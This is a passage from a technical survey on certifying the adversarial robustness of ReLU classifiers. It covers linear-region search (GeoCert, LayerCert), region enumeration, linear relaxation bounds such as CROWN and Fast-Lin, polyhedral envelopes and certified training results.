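Linear regions form a complex because the neurons' boundaries match on both sides of every facet. The first layer's hyperplanes run through the whole input space, so they cannot end halfway along a facet. A neuron in a later layer has a different hyperplane in each region of the layers before it, but its pre-activation is continuous, so the hyperplanes on the two sides of a facet meet that facet in the same points. The margins are also continuous, so if we cut every linear region along the decision boundary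 and keep the side where class c wins, the remaining polytopes still form a complex. In the toy network, the set of inputs that receive class A consists of four such polytopes. They have 11 inequalities between them, and the boundary of the whole set has three facets.

Each facet between two linear regions lies on the hyperplane of some neuron. Unless the weights take exceptional values, no two neurons share a hyperplane, so crossing the facet switches exactly one neuron on or off. A program gets the inequalities of the next region by changing that neuron's entry in the on/off pattern and repeating the recursion that gave the first region.

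### The search

GeoCert keeps a queue of facets, ordered by their distance from the input x0. Pieces of the decision boundary count as facets too.

1. Put the facets of x0's own region into the queue.
2. Take out the nearest facet.
3. If it lies on the decision boundary, stop and return its distance.
4. Otherwise, open the region behind it (unless it is already open), add that region's facets to the queue and go back to step 2.

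This order is safe because a straight line from x0 to any point in an unopened region must leave the opened regions through a facet in the queue. The crossing is nearer to x0 than the point is, so no point outside the opened regions can be closer to x0 than the first facet in the queue. That facet's distance from x0 is therefore a certified radius at every stage of the search.

In the toy network, the search starts at x0 = (−0.5, 0), in the region where both neurons are off. This region has two facets, both at l∞ distance 0.25, so the certified radius is at first 0.25. Crossing the upper facet turns z1 on and leads to a region that adds two facets to the queue: one at distance 0.5, where z2 also turns on, and a piece of the decision boundary at 1.25. The region behind the lower facet is the mirror image of this one and adds the same two distances. The nearest facets are now at 0.5, which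 raises the certified radius to 0.5. They lead to the region where both neurons are on, whose decision boundary is the line x1 = 1, at distance 1.5. The next facet in the queue is the piece of the decision boundary at 1.25, so GeoCert stops and returns 1.25, the true radius.

The queue must use the distance to the facet itself, which can be greater than the distance to its hyperplane. For example, the facet at distance 0.5, where z2 switches on while z1 is already on, lies on the line x1 = x2. That line passes within 0.25 of x0, but its nearest point, (−0.25, −0.25), lies on a different facet. Finding the distance to each facet requires solving a convex program, and a region can have as many facets as the network has hidden neurons.

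An attack can reduce this work, because any adversarial example it finds gives an upper bound on the radius, and GeoCert can ignore everything further away. A quick calculation shows which hyperplanes miss the remaining box of inputs, and GeoCert doesn't have to solve convex programs for their facets. Neurons that are stable within the box have no facets there.

### Adding the margin to the distance

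A search ordered by distance alone also opens regions where the margin is so large that no decision boundary can be near. To avoid this, Jordan and colleagues replace the distance of a point y with a potential:

φ(y) = distance from x0 to y + the minimum over rival classes j of (f_c(y) − f_j(y)) / L_j.

Here L_j is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the margin over class j. The added term is a lower bound on the distance from y to the decision boundary. A facet's potential is the smallest value of φ on that facet.

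The algorithm remains exact with this change. A step straight outwards from x0 raises the distance by the length of the step and can lower the added term by at most that much, so φ never decreases along a straight line out from x0. The argument about straight lines therefore still holds. On the decision boundary the added term is zero and φ equals the distance, so the first piece of the boundary to leave the queue is still the nearest one.

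The margin in the toy network has Lipschitz constant 2, which gives these values:

| Facet | Distance | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| From both off to z1 on | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| From both off to z2 on | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| From z1 on to both on | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| From z2 on to both on | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Decision boundary, z1 on | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Decision boundary, z2 on | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Decision boundary, both on | 1.5 | 1.5 |

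After GeoCert examines x0's region, the lowest potential in the queue is 1.25, so it has already certified the true radius. It then crosses a facet with that potential and finds the decision boundary behind it, also at 1.25. The region where both neurons are on lies behind facets with potential 1.5, so GeoCert never has to search it.

The potential at x0 is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, so the search starts from the Lipschitz certificate and improves on it. Jordan and colleagues take their constants from Fast-Lip, a fast method for bounding the Lipschitz constant near an input. However, φ contains a minimum over rivals and is not convex, so each facet needs one convex program per rival. Using the potential reduced the average number of opened regions from 90.3 to 27.5 on a network with 40 hidden neurons for all ten MNIST digits, and from 17.1 to 9.7 on one with 70 hidden neurons.

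### What GeoCert achieved

Jordan and colleagues compared GeoCert with Fast-Lip and a mixed-integer solver on 128 MNIST images, using networks that only distinguished the digit 1 from the digit 7. The table shows average radii and times.

| Hidden neurons and norm | Fast-Lip radius | Exact radius | GeoCert time | Mixed-integer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, l∞ | 0.136 | 0.191 | 1.30 s | 0.95 s |
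| 70, l2 | 1.289 | 1.555 | 4.79 s | 4.03 s |
| 40, l∞ | 0.132 | 0.187 | 4.03 s | 0.69 s |
| 40, l2 | 1.319 | 1.607 | 21.85 s | 5.83 s |

Fast-Lip took about a hundredth of a second and certified 71% to 83% of the exact radius. GeoCert found the exact radius but was slower than the mixed-integer solver in all four cases. It took longer on the network with fewer neurons, because that network has more linear regions near the data. When it searched regions in order of distance, GeoCert opened an average of 25.6 regions in the smaller network and 5.1 in the larger one.

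GeoCert's advantage is that it can still certify a radius when it runs out of time. Jordan and colleagues gave GeoCert and a mixed-integer solver, both exact methods, five minutes per image on a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, which was too short for either to finish. On five random images, GeoCert certified l2 radii between 1.356 and 2.499, Fast-Lip between 1.319 and 1.975, and the solver either 1.0 or 2.0. The solver tested only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so a finer series of tests might have narrowed the gap.

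These networks are much smaller than even a small convolutional network, which has several thousand hidden neurons. They also had very few linear regions for their size. When Jordan and colleagues enlarged a box around sample images until it contained every valid image, they counted at most 73 regions in the 70-neuron network, which has 2^70 conceivable on/off patterns. The networks were trained with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which may partly explain the low count.

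### Searching layer by layer

GeoCert treats all hidden neurons alike. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) introduces LayerCert, an algorithm that saves work by using the order of the layers. The first layer's hyperplanes divide the input space into large regions, the second layer's hyperplanes divide each of those into smaller ones, and so on. LayerCert keeps these regions in its queue, each defined only by the neurons up to some layer.

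When LayerCert takes a partial region from the queue, it finds the subregion in the next layer that contains the partial region's nearest point to x0, and puts this subregion into the queue at the same distance. This step takes only an evaluation of the network. LayerCert also computes the distances to neighbouring regions that differ in one neuron of the current layer and lie in the same larger region. A region defined by all the layers is an ordinary linear region, and LayerCert checks it for a decision boundary.

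LayerCert solves fewer convex programs than GeoCert, partly because it computes only one distance for each region, even if several facets lead into it. In the toy network, two facets lead to the region where both neurons are on, and GeoCert measures both. LayerCert also does not measure the facets of earlier neurons again when it works on a later layer. Its programs for the early layers are smaller, because they leave out the inequalities of later neurons. Lim and colleagues prove that, if both algorithms order regions by distance, each LayerCert program can be paired with a different GeoCert program that includes all of its constraints. The proof excludes the case where the nearest adversarial example is at exactly the same distance as some region.

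The nested regions also let LayerCert discard many linear regions at once. If interval arithmetic shows that no decision boundary passes through a partial region, LayerCert drops everything inside it. It can also start by using CROWN to compute a linear lower bound on the margin. Any decision boundary within the budget must lie in the half-space where this bound is zero or negative, so the search can start from the half-space's nearest point and ignore facets outside it.

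Lim and colleagues tested both algorithms on 100 images of the digits 1 and 7 in the l∞ norm, up to a radius of 0.3. They gave each image at most half an hour on a single processor core. The table shows the average number of convex programs and the average time.

| Hidden layers | GeoCert, by distance | GeoCert, with potential | LayerCert, basic | LayerCert, with both bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
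| 3 of 20 neurons | 3,298 (212 s) | 1,055 (90 s) | 1,618 (63 s) | 613 (23 s) |
| 2 of 50 neurons | 1,740 (253 s) | 507 (118 s) | 1,620 (112 s) | 378 (24 s) |
| 3 of 50 neurons | 1,567 (410 s) | 924 (317 s) | 3,132 (240 s) | 1,844 (128 s) |

Every method ran out of time on some images for the network with three layers of 50 neurons. A faster method solves more programs before the time limit, so the counts for this network seem to contradict the theorem. The full version of LayerCert was about four times as fast as GeoCert with the potential on the first network and five times as fast on the second. The largest network tested had 200 hidden neurons.

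### Measuring to the hyperplane

Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification*, gain far more speed by avoiding the convex programs. For a given budget, their algorithm measures the distance from x0 to each neuron's whole hyperplane. Each distance takes one dot product, and a graphics processor can compute many of them in parallel. If a hyperplane is within the budget, the algorithm queues the region behind it. It proves robustness if it empties the queue without finding a decision boundary within the budget.

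A hyperplane is never further away than the facet it contains, so the algorithm cannot miss a region within the budget, but it may open regions outside it. In the toy network with a budget of 0.3, the line x1 = x2 is only 0.25 from x0, so the algorithm opens all four regions, even though the box of radius 0.3 does not touch the region where both neurons are on.

The more serious loss occurs at the decision boundary, which lies on a hyperplane within each linear region. If that hyperplane is within the budget, the algorithm evaluates the network at the hyperplane's nearest point. If the prediction there differs or is tied, the point is an adversarial example. Otherwise the point lies outside the region, and another part of the hyperplane may or may not cross the region within the budget. Checking this would require solving a convex program, so the algorithm returns "unknown" instead. It is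 therefore sound but incomplete. Fromherz and colleagues continued the search after such a result, because it often finds a real adversarial example later. This reduced the number of unknowns from 40 to 15 over four MNIST networks with 100 images each.

The table compares the algorithm with GeoCert for an l2 budget of 0.25, with 100 images per network and a time limit of two minutes per image. Times are medians.

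| Network | Projections: time | Robust | Unknown | Timed out | GeoCert: time | Robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 | 0.012 s | 87 | 4 | 1 | 11 s | 82 | 9 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 20 | 0.17 s | 79 | 5 | 7 | 79 s | 49 | 42 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 20 | 7.4 s | 44 | 3 | 37 | over 120 s | 10 | 80 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 40 | 6.7 s | 54 | 3 | 37 | over 120 s | 16 | 73 |
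| Fashion-MNIST, 20 layers of 100, regularized | 0.057 s | 86 | 7 | 0 | over 120 s | 42 | 50 |

The fast algorithm proved more images robust than GeoCert did on every network, because GeoCert timed out on far more images than the fast algorithm returned "unknown" for as a result of using projections. But the fast algorithm still timed out on more than a third of the images for an MNIST network with only 120 hidden neurons. It handled the Fashion-MNIST network with 2,000 neurons because Fromherz and colleagues had trained that network with Croce and colleagues' regularizer, which moves the neurons' hyperplanes away from the data.

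The method scaled to a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 trained with Xiao and colleagues' stability penalty. For an l2 budget of 0.1, it proved 86 of 100 predictions robust and found adversarial examples for the other 14, in a median time of 0.058 seconds. The penalty had made the network easy to verify but much less accurate, and only 27 of the 86 robust predictions were correct.

The method is less suited to the l∞ norm, in which a hyperplane can have many nearest points. The algorithm tests an arbitrary one, which may not be the one that changes the prediction. On the smallest MNIST network with an l∞ budget of 0.01, GeoCert found adversarial examples for five images. The projection method found none and returned "unknown" for six.

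If the algorithm processes hyperplanes in order of distance, it can also report a certified radius when it stops early. On a Fashion-MNIST network with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, it certified an average l2 radius of 0.083 after a minute. Fast-Lin needed less than two seconds but certified only 0.021.

### Listing every region

When a network has only a few inputs, as in many control systems, a program can list all its linear regions. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, do this with a walk much like GeoCert's, except that it crosses every facet within a chosen domain and doesn't order them by distance. At each region, linear programs determine which neurons' inequalities form facets and which are redundant. The resulting list also gives the exact preimage of any polyhedron of outputs, meaning all the inputs that the network maps into it. To find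 every input in the domain that a classifier assigns to class c, one adds to each region's inequalities the condition that c has the highest score.

To list every region, an algorithm must also handle facets where several neurons switch together. For example, if a second-layer neuron receives only the output of one first-layer neuron, with a positive weight and no constant term, both switch on at the same hyperplane. Vincent and Schwager prove that a neuron can switch at a facet only if its inequality coincides with the facet's or its pre-activation is zero throughout the current region. Their algorithm checks these neurons and sets their states for the region on the other side.

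The largest example in the RPM paper is a network that models a taxiing aircraft using a camera to follow the centreline of a runway. The network has more than a thousand hidden neurons but only two inputs, the aircraft's sideways position and its heading. RPM found 244,920 linear regions in three hours.

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues published *Hyperlyve*, a much faster tool, in November 2026. It uses the same nesting of layers as LayerCert. Once Hyperlyve has found a region of the first layer, the regions inside it do not depend on what happens elsewhere, so a separate processor core can list them without consulting a shared record. Yarbrough and colleagues ran it on a 64-core machine and compared it with RPM and Relucent, another 2026 tool, which are the only other tools they know of that return the exact inequalities of every region. One earlier method that runs on graphics processors,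 for example, returns the regions' corners instead.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Linear regions | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 8 | 128 | 734 | 3.8 s | 36.5 s | 4.6 s |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 350 s | 1,212 s | 8.0 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 78 s |
| Rejoin (aerospace control) | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 940 s |

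Yarbrough and colleagues use the list to prove that a control system settles at its resting point. They train a ReLU network as a Lyapunov function, which must be zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every path the system can take. The function is affine on each linear region, so they can show it is positive by checking only the corners. To show that it decreases, they must bound the product of its gradient, which is constant within a region, and the system's equations.

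On this task, listing the regions first was faster than giving the whole problem to α,β-CROWN. For epidemic models with seven to ten variables, Hyperlyve finished in just over three seconds, while α,β-CROWN, running on a graphics processor, reached the one-hour limit. But the Lyapunov networks for these models had only 24 hidden neurons and fewer than 200 linear regions.

Whether listing every region is practical depends more on the number of inputs than on the number of neurons. Vincent and Schwager estimate that a network with N neurons and n inputs has about N^n regions. Each region also has more facets when there are more inputs. If the hyperplanes run through the whole space, as those of a first layer do, regions have on average at most twice as many facets as there are inputs, however many neurons there are. This limit is 10 for ACAS Xu, which has 5 inputs, and 1,568 for MNIST images,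 which have 784 pixels.

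## A polyhedron from linear lower bounds on the margin

Methods that search linear regions use the exact margin in each one, but they must examine the regions one at a time, and a typical image has far too many around it. For each rival class, linear relaxation replaces the exact margin with one affine function that stays below it throughout the perturbation budget, however many linear regions the budget crosses. The inputs where all these functions are positive form a polyhedron, and the part of it inside the budget is a certified region.

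### Two lines for each unstable neuron

Let l and u be the lower and upper bounds on a neuron's pre-activation z over the budget. A neuron needs an approximation only if it is unstable, meaning l < 0 < u, because a stable neuron is already linear over the budget.

The upper bound follows from the ReLU's convexity. Between l and u, the graph of a convex function lies on or below the straight line that joins its end points, which here are (l, 0) and (u, u). So

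ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l).

This line is the lowest linear upper bound on the ReLU at every point of the interval, because any such bound must pass on or above both end points.

The lower bound on the ReLU can be any line α·z with slope α from 0 to 1, since α·z is then at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. The line equals the ReLU where the neuron is off if α = 0, and where it is on if α = 1. The final bound is valid for any α in this range, but a poor choice makes it looser.

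For a box of radius 1 around x0 = (−0.5, 0) in the toy network, each pre-activation z ranges from −2.5 to 1.5, and the upper line is 0.375·(z + 2.5). The error is largest at z = 0, where the line equals 0.94 and the neuron outputs 0.

### Carrying the bounds back to the input

The margin of c over j is an affine function of the last hidden layer's outputs, and its coefficients are the differences between the two classes' weights. To bound it from below, replace each unstable neuron that has a positive coefficient with its lower line, and each one that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. The result is affine in that layer's pre-activations, which are in turn affine in the outputs of the layer before. Substituting them gives new coefficients, and the same replacement works again one layer down. At the input this leaves

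f_c(x) − f_j(x) ≥ U_j·x + p_j for every x in the budget,

with a vector U_j and a constant p_j for each rival class.

Subtracting the two scores before bounding them can give a tighter bound on the margin, because a neuron that raises both scores equally cancels out. Bounding the scores separately would let the same neuron take a low value in the bound for class c and a high value in the bound for class j.

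The procedure needs l and u for every hidden neuron. In the first layer, a pre-activation is an affine function of the input, so the dual norm gives its exact range. In later layers, the program treats each pre-activation like a margin and bounds it from above and below, using the lines it already has for the earlier layers. For m layers of n neurons, the total computation grows like m²n³. All these ranges depend on the budget, so the final inequality holds only for inputs within it.

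On a ball of radius ε around x0, the smallest value of the affine bound is

U_j·x0 + p_j − ε·(dual norm of U_j).

If this number is positive for every rival, the whole budget is a certified region.

In the toy network, A's score is constant and both ReLUs enter the margin with coefficient −1, so only the upper lines matter. For the box of radius 1, the bound is

2 − 0.375·(z1 + 2.5) − 0.375·(z2 + 2.5) = 0.125 − 0.75·x1,

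because z1 + z2 = 2·x1. For any radius ε above 0.25, the same calculation gives a smallest value of 2.75 − 3ε on the box. This is positive for every ε below 11/12, or about 0.92. A box of nearly that size reaches into all four linear regions, and a single affine function certifies it. The certificate from one linear region stopped at 0.25, and the true radius is 1.25.

The Lipschitz certificate's radius of 1.0 is slightly larger, but it requires the exact Lipschitz constant. The radius is 0.5 with the product of the layers' constants, which a program can compute for a large network.

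### Wong and Kolter's dual, Fast-Lin and CROWN

Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, derived these bounds through linear programming. Their "adversarial polytope" is the set of all score vectors that the network can produce from inputs in the budget, whereas a certified region is a set of inputs. Despite its name, the adversarial polytope is generally not convex, so Wong and Kolter enclose it in a convex set by allowing each unstable neuron to output any value in the triangle between the ReLU and its upper line. If the predicted class has the highest score at every point of this outer set, no input in the budget can change the prediction.

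For the toy network and a box of radius 1, A always scores 2 and B scores between 0 and 1.5, so the true set of score pairs is a line segment. In the outer set, B's score can reach 2.25, so the set includes pairs in which B scores higher than A, although no input in the box produces them. A looser outer set of scores therefore gives a smaller certified set of inputs.

Minimising the margin over the outer set is a linear program with a variable for every activation, and a verifier would have to solve one for each image and rival class. Wong and Kolter avoid this by using the dual problem, because any feasible solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the original minimum. They show that the dual has the form of a network that runs backwards through the layers, much like backpropagation, with one free number α between 0 and 1 for each unstable neuron. They set every α to u/(u − l) and compute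 the bound in a single backward pass.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, derived the same bounds directly from the lines. Their algorithm, Fast-Lin, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l), so the two are parallel. The upper and lower bounds on a score then differ only in the constant, which saves computation. Weng and colleagues point out that this procedure is identical to Wong and Kolter's, though the derivations have little in common.

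CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, chooses the lower slope for each neuron separately. The area between the line α·z and the ReLU is

α·l²/2 + (1 − α)·u²/2.

This is linear in α, so it is smallest at α = 1 when u is larger than |l|, and at α = 0 when u is smaller. CROWN's adaptive version chooses α by this rule.

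In the toy network, the slope of the lower line affects the certified radius at the input (1.5, 2), where B wins by 1.5 and z2 is −0.5. Since z1 stays positive over the boxes considered, the only line needed is a lower one for z2. Fast-Lin certifies an l∞ radius of 0.67. CROWN sets the slope to 0 and certifies 0.75, which is the true radius. A slope of 1 would certify only 0.5. At x0 all the methods certify 11/12, because no lower line is needed.

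Zhang and colleagues tested networks with 1,024 neurons per layer and found that CROWN's l∞ radii were 21% larger than Fast-Lin's on a four-layer MNIST network and 26% larger on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, though CROWN took about twice as long. CROWN also works with smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. These are convex on one side of zero and concave on the other, so chords and tangents can serve as the bounding lines. Networks that use these functions have no linear regions, so certificates based on such regions don't apply to them.

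### How loose the bounds are

On small networks, the certified radius can be compared with the exact one. Weng and colleagues took 100 MNIST images, chose a random rival class for each, and computed the exact l∞ radius with Reluplex, a complete verifier. For a two-layer network with 20 neurons per layer, the exact radius averaged 0.078. Fast-Lin certified an average of 0.031 and ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. Solving the linear programs in full raised the certified average only to 0.032. Almost all of the gap therefore came from replacing the ReLUs with triangles, and no choice of slopes can remove that part.

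The gap widens with depth. On networks too large for Reluplex, the exact radius lies between the radius that Fast-Lin certifies and the size of the smallest change that an attack finds. The table gives the averages for MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer.

| Layers | Certified by Fast-Lin | Found by attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.129 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.148 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.130 | 16 |

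The attack's figure hardly changes with depth, so the ratio grows mostly because the bounds get looser. Each layer's ranges are computed from the lines of the layers before it, and wider ranges make more neurons unstable and their lines less accurate. Verifiers can recover much of the loss by splitting unstable neurons into their on and off cases, which takes more computation. But Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to come within a factor of about ln n of the smallest adversarial change in the l1 norm, where n is the number of neurons.

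### The polyhedral envelope

Fast-Lin and CROWN use their linear bounds to test whether they can certify the whole budget, and if the test fails, they certify nothing for that budget. In the toy network with ε = 1, the smallest value of the bound is −0.25, so the test fails. But the bound is 0.125 − 0.75·x1, which is positive wherever x1 is below 1/6. This half-plane contains 83% of the box. Its edge is at distance 1/6 + 0.5 = 2/3 from x0, so the same bound certifies a radius of 2/3 even though the test failed.

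Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2019), in *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization*, turned this observation into a certifier. The inequalities U_j·x + p_j ≥ 0, one for each rival class, define a polyhedron that they call the polyhedral envelope. The distance from x0 to its boundary is

d = the minimum over rival classes j of (U_j·x0 + p_j) / (dual norm of U_j),

or 0 if any of the numerators is negative. The certified radius is the smaller of ε and d. An input closer than ε lies in the budget, where the bounds hold, and an input closer than d lies where they are positive.

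The formula resembles Croce and colleagues' theorem, which takes the smaller of the distance to the edge of the linear region and the distance to the local decision boundary. Here the budget replaces the linear region, so the nearest neuron's hyperplane no longer limits the radius and the user can choose how far to look. However, the certifier's radius is only a lower bound, whereas the theorem sometimes gives an exact answer.

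Increasing ε enlarges the set on which the bounds hold, but it also makes more neurons unstable and moves their upper lines further from the ReLU, which brings the envelope closer to x0. In the toy network, d equals 2ε(5 − 4ε)/(4ε − 1) for ε between 0.25 and 1.25.

| Budget ε | Distance d to the envelope | Radius from the yes-or-no test | Radius from the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
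| 0.8 | 1.31 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | none | 0.67 |
| 1.1 | 0.39 | none | 0.39 |
| 1.25 | 0 | none | none |

As long as d exceeds ε, both methods certify a radius of exactly ε. Both reach their largest radius where d equals ε, here at 11/12. For larger ε, the yes-or-no test certifies nothing, while the envelope's radius shrinks gradually. The envelope therefore cannot certify a larger ball than the yes-or-no test can from the same linear bounds with a well-chosen budget. It is useful when the budget is fixed in advance, and it makes the best budget quicker to find.

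Fast-Lin and CROWN find the best ε by bisection. In ordinary bisection, a failed test gives only an upper bound on the best ε. The envelope also gives a lower bound, the certified radius d. Suppose the search on the toy network starts between 0 and 2, and the test at 1 fails. Ordinary bisection narrows the range to between 0 and 1, but the envelope narrows it to between 0.67 and 1. With the envelope, the next test is at 0.83, which succeeds and leaves a range of width 0.17. Ordinary bisection next tests 0.5, which leaves a range of width 0.5.

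Liu and colleagues report that the envelope saved about 25% of the steps on networks with one hidden layer and about 10% on convolutional ones. The extra distance calculation adds almost no time. One certification pass over the CIFAR-10 test set took 219 seconds with the envelope and 218 with CROWN.

For CIFAR-10 with the budget fixed at 2/255, between 10% and 20% of the test images failed the yes-or-no test but received a certified radius from the envelope. For the network with the lowest robust error, these partial certificates raised the average certified radius from 0.0033 to 0.0040. They didn't change the certified robust error, which treats an image as certified only if its whole budget is, so they don't help an application that has to withstand every change up to 2/255.

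A partial certificate has a more practical use inside a complete verifier. *Clip-and-Verify* cuts away the part of a box where the linear bound is non-negative, since that part is already certified, and continues with the rest. LayerCert starts its search from a CROWN bound for the same reason. In the toy network with ε = 1, the part left after cutting is the strip where x1 lies between 1/6 and 0.5. On this strip the pre-activations range only from −0.83 to 1.5, so the upper lines fit more closely, and the new bound on the margin is at least 0.29. Two rounds of linear bounds therefore certify the whole box of radius 1, which one round could not.

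### Training networks to have a distant envelope

Wong and Kolter put their bound into the training loss. The backward pass that computes the bound is a network, so training can adjust the weights to lower the worst loss over the outer set. A convolutional MNIST network trained this way had a proven robust error below 5.8% for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. They also proposed using the bound to flag possible adversarial images. If the network provably gives the same class for every change to an image within the budget, that image cannot be an adversarial copy of a nearby one with a different prediction. Flagging every image for which this proof fails catches all such copies, but also flags some harmless images.

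Liu and colleagues trained with a penalty on the envelope instead. It has the same form as Croce and colleagues' penalty on nearby hyperplanes:

max(0, 1 − d_j/t), summed over the nearest faces of the envelope.

Here d_j is the signed distance from the training input to the face for rival j, and t is a target, usually 1.5 times the budget. The distance is negative when the input violates that face's inequality. The version with adversarial training measures the distance from an attacked copy of the input. Because the bounds take a lot of memory, the program computes the penalty for only a random part of each batch.

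The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. All entries are percentages of the test images, and the last column comes from a mixed-integer solver.

| Training method | Clean error | Error under attack | Robust error proved by linear bounds | Exact robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and colleagues' regularizer, with adversarial training | 35.36 | 49.27 | 59.91 | 54.20 |
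| Wong and Kolter | 39.27 | 46.60 | 53.81 | 48.00 |
| Envelope regularizer, with adversarial training | 26.66 | 43.35 | 57.72 | 47.87 |

The envelope regularizer and Wong and Kolter's method give practically equal exact robust error, but the envelope regularizer gives a far lower clean error. The robust errors match only when the slower solver is used, since the linear bounds alone still certify more images for Wong and Kolter's network. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference in clean error to the target t. The envelope penalty is zero for any face further away than t, whereas Wong and Kolter's loss keeps increasing the margins of images that are already safe. The certified radii support this explanation, because they cluster just above 2/255 in the networks trained with the envelope and spread much further in Wong and Kolter's.

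The regularizer performed worse at large budgets. On a larger MNIST network, Liu and colleagues compared it with CROWN-IBP, a training method that combines CROWN with interval arithmetic. The table shows the exact robust error in percent.

| Budget | CROWN-IBP | Envelope regularizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.90 | 3.52 |
| 0.2 | 7.25 | 7.09 |
| 0.3 | 11.28 | 11.34 |
| 0.4 | 18.58 | 20.12 |

Most neurons are stable and the linear bounds are nearly exact when the budget is small. Liu and colleagues suggest that a large budget makes the loss too uneven as a function of the weights for training to find a good minimum.

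### Why looser bounds train better networks

Later work followed the direction of the CROWN-IBP results. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes its bounds using only interval arithmetic, and they are looser than those from linear relaxation. On the toy network, IBP certifies a radius of only 0.75 because it lets z1 and z2 reach their maximums together, even though raising x2 increases one and decreases the other. Yet training with interval bounds consistently gives better certified accuracy than training with tighter linear bounds.

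*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites two findings that help to explain this. Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter relaxations make the training loss less continuous and harder to minimise. Mao and colleagues found that training on interval bounds changes the network until those bounds become tight, which does not happen with the other methods. The looseness of a bound on an ordinary network is therefore a poor guide to how useful the bound is in training.

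Pure interval training constrains the network so strongly that it loses much of its ordinary accuracy. Newer methods therefore combine interval bounds with attacks. An attack finds one bad input within the budget, so its loss is a lower bound on the worst loss, while the interval loss is an upper bound. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the two. SABR runs an attack, then applies interval bounds to a small box around the input it found. Neither method's training loss is an upper bound on the worst loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. A complete verifier such as α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting, provides the proof after training.

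### The leading methods in 2025 and 2026

Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a network with the same architecture that has had only adversarial training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-Dist, which trains the new network to reproduce the teacher's activations just before the last layer. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains the new network to give an attacked image the class probabilities that the teacher gives the original.

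The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each method classifies correctly and the percentage for which a verifier also proves that no change to the image within the budget alters the answer. Melis and colleagues collected the figures, taking those for IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP from CTBench, a 2025 benchmark that tuned these methods systematically.

| Method | Clean accuracy, 2/255 | Certified accuracy, 2/255 | Clean accuracy, 8/255 | Certified accuracy, 8/255 |
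|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

At 2/255, MTL-IBP had the best certified accuracy in the 2025 figures, and AD-CERT has the best in the 2026 figures. The envelope regularizer's exact robust error at 2/255 corresponds to a certified accuracy of 52.13%, on a much smaller network. At 8/255, SortNet has the best certified accuracy. It is not a ReLU network, and its Lipschitz constant is known by design. On TinyImageNet, with 200 classes and a budget of 1/255, AD-CERT has the best certified accuracy at 28.19%, followed by CC-Dist at 27.88%. CC-Dist has better clean accuracy, 43.78% against 40.06%.

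The teachers show that resisting attacks is very different from being provably robust. At 2/255, AD-CERT's teacher classifies 88.67% of images correctly, and 72.41% under a strong set of attacks. A complete verifier could not prove the teacher robust on any of the first ten images it tried, even with 1,000 seconds for each. The student classifies 68.39% correctly under the same attacks, and the verifier proves it robust on nearly all of those.

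Differences of less than a point between these methods may come more from tuning than from the methods. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP equally, with 300 trials for each benchmark. They looked for every setting that no other setting beat in both clean and certified accuracy, rather than picking one setting per method. Retuning alone improved SABR by more than one point in both measures at 2/255, which is more than AD-CERT's lead over MTL-IBP in the table. With equal tuning, SABR was the best choice for high clean accuracy at small budgets, and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy.

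At 8/255, all four methods, including plain IBP from 2018, contributed some of the best settings. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that certified training at larger budgets has barely improved since then. Researchers commonly choose settings by their results on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues chose them on held-out training images instead, every method did worse on CIFAR-10, so many published certified accuracies are probably too high.

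## Covering the safe part of a domain with many polytopes

One set of linear bounds gives one polytope, which often misses many safe inputs because the bounds are loose. A program can cover more of them by splitting the domain into pieces, computing new bounds on each piece and collecting the polytopes. This is useful even when the prediction changes somewhere in the domain, since the polytopes still identify regions where it cannot change.

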